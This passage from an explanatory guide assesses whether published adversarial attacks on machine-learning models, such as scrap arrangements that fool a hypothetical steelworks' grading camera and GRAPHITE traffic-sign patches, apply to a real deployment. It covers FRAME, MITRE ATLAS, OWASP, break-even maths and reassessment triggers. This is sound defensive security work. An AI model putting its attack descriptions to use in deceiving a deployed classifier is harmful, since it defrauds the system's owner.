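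Suppose the engineers try the chosen arrangement on 56 poor loads at the new yard, and none gets too high a grade. If the true rate were 11.1%, this would happen only about 0.14% of the time. Something about the new yard, such as the camera's angle, probably makes the arrangement less effective.

Pooling the results would hide this difference. Adding the 56 local failures to the 121 effective loads from the old yard gives a combined success rate of 7.6%, which still looks profitable for the supplier. Based on the local loads alone, the rate is below 5.3% with 95% confidence. The engineers should use the local figure for this arrangement and should not rely on the old yard's results for other arrangements until they know why the two yards differ.

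## Turning the evidence into a decision and knowing when to repeat it

By now the engineers at the hypothetical steelworks know what access a supplier has, which arrangements of scrap can reach the camera, and how often the best arrangement worked in a test. The company still has to decide whether to act and how long that decision will remain valid.

### Three possible verdicts

An assessment can end in one of three verdicts.

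- The attack applies. Someone with a motive has the necessary access, and the attack pays even at the low end of its measured success rate. A confirmed incident at the company is also enough.
- The attack does not apply under stated conditions. At least one check shows that it cannot work or cannot pay, and the assessor lists the facts that make this true.
- The verdict is undetermined. A check still has no answer, or the measured range includes both profitable and unprofitable rates.

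One reliable barrier is enough to conclude that an attack does not apply to a deployment, but concluding that it does apply requires evidence about every step of the attack. The barrier must be a fact about the deployment or a result from its own data. Failure on a surrogate model or a low success rate at another site is not enough.

The published attack that needs 1,000 queries does not apply to the steelworks unless suppliers pool their invoices on a large scale or find a faster way to see grades. We can't determine whether the adapted arrangement of scrap applies, because the interval for its effect includes 5.3 percentage points, the level at which a supplier who risks no penalty breaks even.

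More testing could settle the question but may cost more than it saves. At the estimated increase of 4 points, a supplier who manipulated all 156 loads in a year would cost the steelworks about 5,900 euros (156 × 0.04 × 950). The 1,400-load test would cost 70,000 euros, about as much as 12 such suppliers would cost it in a year. Tipping loads out before photographing them might cost less and make the exact rate unimportant.

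### What to record

OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a free guide from a software security organisation, points out that a test result depends on the data, threat model, model version, configuration and operating context. It recommends recording all of them with the result. The entries below are an invented example of the steelworks' record for the adapted attack.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Attack | The paper's method, with the version of its code and the engineers' changes |
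| Attacker | One supplier who sees only its own invoices and wants a better grade |
| Deployment | Version numbers of the model, camera software and grading rules |
| Data | 200 poor loads from nine suppliers, with the first and last delivery dates |
| Tests | Published result reproduced; 12 loads overgraded with the attack and 4 without; all other variants and their results |
| Conditions assumed | Random inspections, no preview of grades, loads photographed on the truck |
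| Decision | Break-even rate, verdict, date and the person responsible |

A positive verdict needs enough detail for another engineer to reproduce the successful attack. The most important part of a negative verdict is the list of conditions it depends on, because someone has to notice when one of them stops being true. An undetermined verdict should include the missing fact, what it would take to find it, and what the company will do in the meantime.

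### How FRAME ranks attacks

Most companies can't test every published attack, so they need a way to choose which to examine first. *FRAME* gives a five-step method for ranking the types of attack that one kind of attacker, such as a customer or an employee, could make on one system.

1. The system's owner answers 33 questions. Eleven ask how much harm various attacks would do, 18 ask about conditions that help or hinder the attacker, and four ask about the model and its data. ChatGPT rewords the questions to suit the system.
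2. Each of the 18 conditions is a feasibility factor with a score from 0 to 1. Examples are how easily the attacker can change training labels and how much feedback the model gives. For each attack, the framework multiplies the scores of the relevant factors, separately for digital and physical versions.
3. It takes the logarithm of each product and rescales the results, so that the most feasible attack gets 1 and the least feasible gets 0.
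4. It estimates each attack's success rate from a dataset of published attacks. If no record matches the system exactly, it relaxes the criteria step by step and gives closer matches more weight.
5. It combines feasibility, success rate and harm into a risk score out of 10.

The last step uses these formulas:

likelihood = feasibility × success rate

overall likelihood = 1 − (1 − digital likelihood) × (1 − physical likelihood)

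risk = 10 × overall likelihood × impact.

Suppose the digital form of an attack has a feasibility of 0.1 and a success rate of 90%, and the physical form has a feasibility of 0.5 and a success rate of 40%. Their likelihoods are 0.09 and 0.20, which combine to 0.272. With an impact of 0.8, the risk is about 2.2. According to the paper's text, impact should rise with the number and severity of the harms, but the printed formula multiplies (1 − severity) over all the harms, which makes impact fall. Anyone implementing the formula should probably subtract the product from 1.

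To build the dataset, the researchers searched for papers published since 2010 in leading journals and conferences and used GPT-4o to extract each attack's conditions and success rate. They checked 50 records by hand and gave them an average accuracy score of 0.8. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers.

The researchers tried the framework on six real systems: a model that ranks product reviews, a malware classifier for email, a controller that steers traffic in a mobile network, an image-quality ranker, a satellite beam controller and a model that judges product relevance. Developers and researchers who worked with each system answered the questions, then said whether they agreed that the five top-ranked attacks were the most serious. Three experts in adversarial machine learning also read and discussed the results, then filled in a joint questionnaire in which they rated the overall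 accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average.

These ratings show that the rankings looked sensible to people who had already seen them. The experts did not first rank the attacks independently, and nobody tested the attacks on the six systems. The experts suggested adding a question about the number of queries, the factor that ruled out the 1,000-query attack at the steelworks.

Because of the rescaling in the third step, the scores also can't show whether any attack is likely, only how the attacks on one system rank against each other. For example, attacks with products of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 get feasibility scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, ignoring a small constant that avoids the logarithm of zero. If the company made all three attacks a hundred times harder, the scores would stay the same. Merging the lists for several models into one, as the researchers suggest, could therefore put a remote threat to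 one model above a serious threat to another.

A demonstration of how the framework accounts for defences also miscalculates the reduction in risk. It multiplies the old risk score by the attack's success rate after adversarial training, but the old score already includes the success rate before training. If training cut the rate from 60% to 30%, the risk should halve, but this method would reduce it by 70%.

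### Rating feasibility within ordinary risk assessment

Ordinary cybersecurity assessments treat risk as the likelihood of an event multiplied by its impact. Hamon and Junklewitz, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2023), propose including attacks on machine learning in these assessments by rating how feasible each one is. They look at reproducibility (whether an analyst can get the attack to work from its paper and code) and applicability (how well it works in conditions the attacker can't control).

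Hamon and Junklewitz tested the idea on GRAPHITE, a white-box attack that designs printed patches for traffic signs. Its developers had reported that the patches worked on 77.53% of digitally altered views of the signs. Hamon and Junklewitz had to fix faults in the published code and find settings that the paper omitted, but their version reached 75.37%. The rate fell to 54.97% when they used different alterations, such as other changes of angle or lighting.

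In a further simulation, a patch that worked 70% of the time under the mildest conditions worked only 7% of the time when the researchers combined a small rotation of the patch with changes in colour, brightness and perspective. They also printed patches on ordinary paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory, where small changes in camera angle could determine whether the attack worked. They concluded that the effort required would currently lower the threat rating, especially since an attacker might get a similar effect by altering a sign at random.

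This approach examines a particular attack instead of averaging over many, so it is closer to the checks at the steelworks. But it has no scale for converting its findings into a likelihood, and it deliberately leaves out the system around the model. Difficulty in reproducing an attack is also a barrier only until someone publishes a working tool, which lets later attackers skip most of the effort.

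### Maturity labels and questions for selecting threats

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. In September 2025 it began to label each technique by the strength of the evidence for its use. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) define three levels:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a security exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
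- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by maturity and that it is now released monthly. The maturity labels help a company decide what to examine first, but they describe a technique in general. A "feasible" technique may work at the steelworks even if a "realized" one is impossible there. Companies may also fail to notice or report attacks, so the lack of a known incident is weak evidence of safety.

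OWASP's guide starts from the system instead. It includes a decision tree for selecting threats, which, according to Snyk's *OWASP AI Exchange*, a security vendor's introduction to the guide, asks:

- Is the model generative?
- Does it retrieve documents to help it answer?
- Does the company run the model itself or use a hosted one?
- Are the inputs sensitive?
- Can the outputs trigger actions?

For AI agents, OWASP adds questions about what harm the agent's actions could do, whether untrusted data can enter, whether the agent keeps a memory, and whether it can send data out. The company uses the answers to narrow the list of threats, then estimates the likelihood and impact of those that remain. The steelworks' grader accepts inputs from suppliers and its output sets a price, so evasion and poisoning belong on its list. Prompt injection does not apply because the grader is not generative.

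The four methods answer different questions about the scrap attack.

| Method | What it rates | What the steelworks would learn |
|---|---|---|
| *FRAME* | Types of attack on one system | Where evasion ranks among possible attacks |
| Hamon and Junklewitz | One published attack | The attack is easy to reproduce (94%) but works much less often at the gate (6% after adaptation) |
| MITRE ATLAS | A general technique | Whether anyone has used the technique outside research |
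| OWASP | Threats to a kind of system | Evasion deserves attention |

### Whether published success rates distort the scores

A score based on published success rates reflects the conditions under which researchers measured those rates. For the attacks that hid traffic signs from commercial cars, a likelihood based on the published average would have been nearly eight times too high.

The attack with the highest published rate never worked in the car tests. This suggests that published rates are not all inflated to a similar degree, so a ranking based on them may be wrong.

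*FRAME* reduces the problem by separating physical from digital attacks, preferring records that resemble the system, and multiplying by feasibility. But a record can match the steelworks' type of model and data and still come from an experiment in which the attacker could edit every pixel. The researchers plan to add new papers automatically, which will help only if those papers test attacks under more realistic conditions.

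A better remedy is for the company to replace the published rate with its own as soon as it has measured one. If the steelworks used its own 6% instead of the invented paper's 95%, the estimated likelihood of the physical attack would fall by a factor of almost 16. Until a company has measured its own rate, it can reasonably use the score to choose what to test, but the score is a poor basis for deciding whether the attack applies.

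### Deciding whether the scrap attack pays

The verdict on the adapted arrangement was undetermined because the calculation ignored what a supplier loses when caught. Suppose it is again 20,000 euros, mostly from future business. Let s be the share of loads on which the attack earns a better grade from the model, q the share of loads that inspectors check, and r the chance that an inspector recognises the manipulation. With 50 euros of preparation and 1,000 euros for a better grade, the supplier's average profit per load is

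1,000 × s × (1 − q) − 50 − 20,000 × q × r.

The attack therefore breaks even at

s = (50 + 20,000 × q × r) / (1,000 × (1 − q)).

The first case assumes that an inspection always reveals the manipulation, so r = 1. If inspectors check 5% of loads, the break-even rate is 1,050/950, which is more than 100%, so even an attack that always fooled the model would lose the supplier 100 euros a load. If they check only 1%, the attack pays if it fools the model more than about 25% of the time, or about 20% if preparation costs nothing. The upper limit from the test was 10.2%, so the attack would not pay at either inspection rate.

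Other assumptions can reverse this result. The table changes one at a time and gives the new break-even rate.

| Assumption | 5% of loads inspected | 1% of loads inspected |
|---|---|---|
| As above | Never pays | 25.3% |
| Inspectors recognise 1 in 20 manipulated loads they check | 10.5% | 6.1% |
| A caught supplier loses only 500 euros | 7.9% | 5.6% |
| A better grade is worth 5,000 euros | 22.1% | 5.1% |
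| The supplier can tell which loads inspectors will check and manipulates only the others | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Any break-even rate below 10.2% would make the verdict undetermined again. Several of these changes are plausible. Inspectors may be unable to tell a deliberate arrangement from ordinary loading, and a supplier about to close down has little future business to lose. A supplier who wrongly believes that inspections are rare may also try an attack that doesn't pay.

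The steelworks can test the most doubtful assumption by giving inspectors manipulated loads without telling them. If they recognised 20 out of 20, the recognition rate r would be at least 86% with 95% confidence. At a 1% inspection rate, the attack would then be profitable only above about 22%.

Harsh penalties also put honest suppliers at risk. If inspectors saw manipulation in 1% of honest loads, an honest supplier inspected eight times a year would have about an 8% chance of being falsely accused each year. The company should get a second opinion before dropping a supplier.

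With these precautions, the steelworks can record that the adapted attack does not apply, provided that inspectors choose at least 1% of loads at random, usually recognise manipulation, and can impose a loss of about 20,000 euros.

### What official texts ask for

NIST AI 100-2 (2025), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks and defences and defines terms for them. An assessor can use these common terms in the record of the assessment, but the guide has no procedure for deciding whether an attack applies to a particular company. *FRAME* makes the same criticism of the 2024 edition, which left owners to set their own priorities.

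Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, which seems to allow a well-documented argument that a particular attack does not apply. OWASP notes that the Act requires documentation of the risk assessment and the reasons for choosing each control.

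*The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as pricing health insurance for individuals, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A model that only prices scrap is probably not high-risk, though the steelworks should confirm this with a lawyer.

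The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025 as TS 104 223. Under these requirements, developers must treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. More detailed standards include ISO/IEC 27090 on AI security and prEN 18282, a draft European standard on cybersecurity for the AI Act.

### When to repeat the assessment

OWASP warns that even changing a threshold can invalidate earlier evidence. After each change, an assessor needs to repeat only the checks that rely on facts the change may have altered.

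| Event | What to repeat first |
|---|---|
| Retraining | The attack on archived photographs of manipulated loads, and a count of disputed labels |
| New camera, lighting or image software | The test with newly photographed loads |
| New supplier or kind of scrap | The access worksheet and a test on that supplier's loads |
| New base model | Attacks crafted on the public model, and a search for backdoor triggers |
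| Changed access, such as a leak or a grade-preview app | The access worksheet |
| Changed prices, penalties or inspections | The break-even calculation |
| A cheaper attack or a reported incident | The access check, then any tests that the new attack requires |

Engineers can practically check the model after every quarterly retraining by using archived photographs. Suppose the adapted arrangement now succeeds against the new model on 25 of the 200 archived loads instead of 12. The interval for the success rate rises to 8.6–17.8%, but the attack still isn't profitable if inspectors check 1% of loads and always recognise manipulation. The engineers can keep their decision, but the margin is smaller and they should find out why.

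A lower count after retraining would be less informative, because the engineers adapted the arrangement to the old model. They should spend some time adapting it to the new model before concluding that retraining helped. If the camera changes, the old photographs no longer represent what the model receives, so the engineers have to prepare real loads again.

Some changes go unannounced, such as inspectors becoming less careful or suppliers starting to compare invoices. Each verdict should therefore have an expiry date, perhaps a year away, when someone rechecks the conditions even if nothing seems to have changed.
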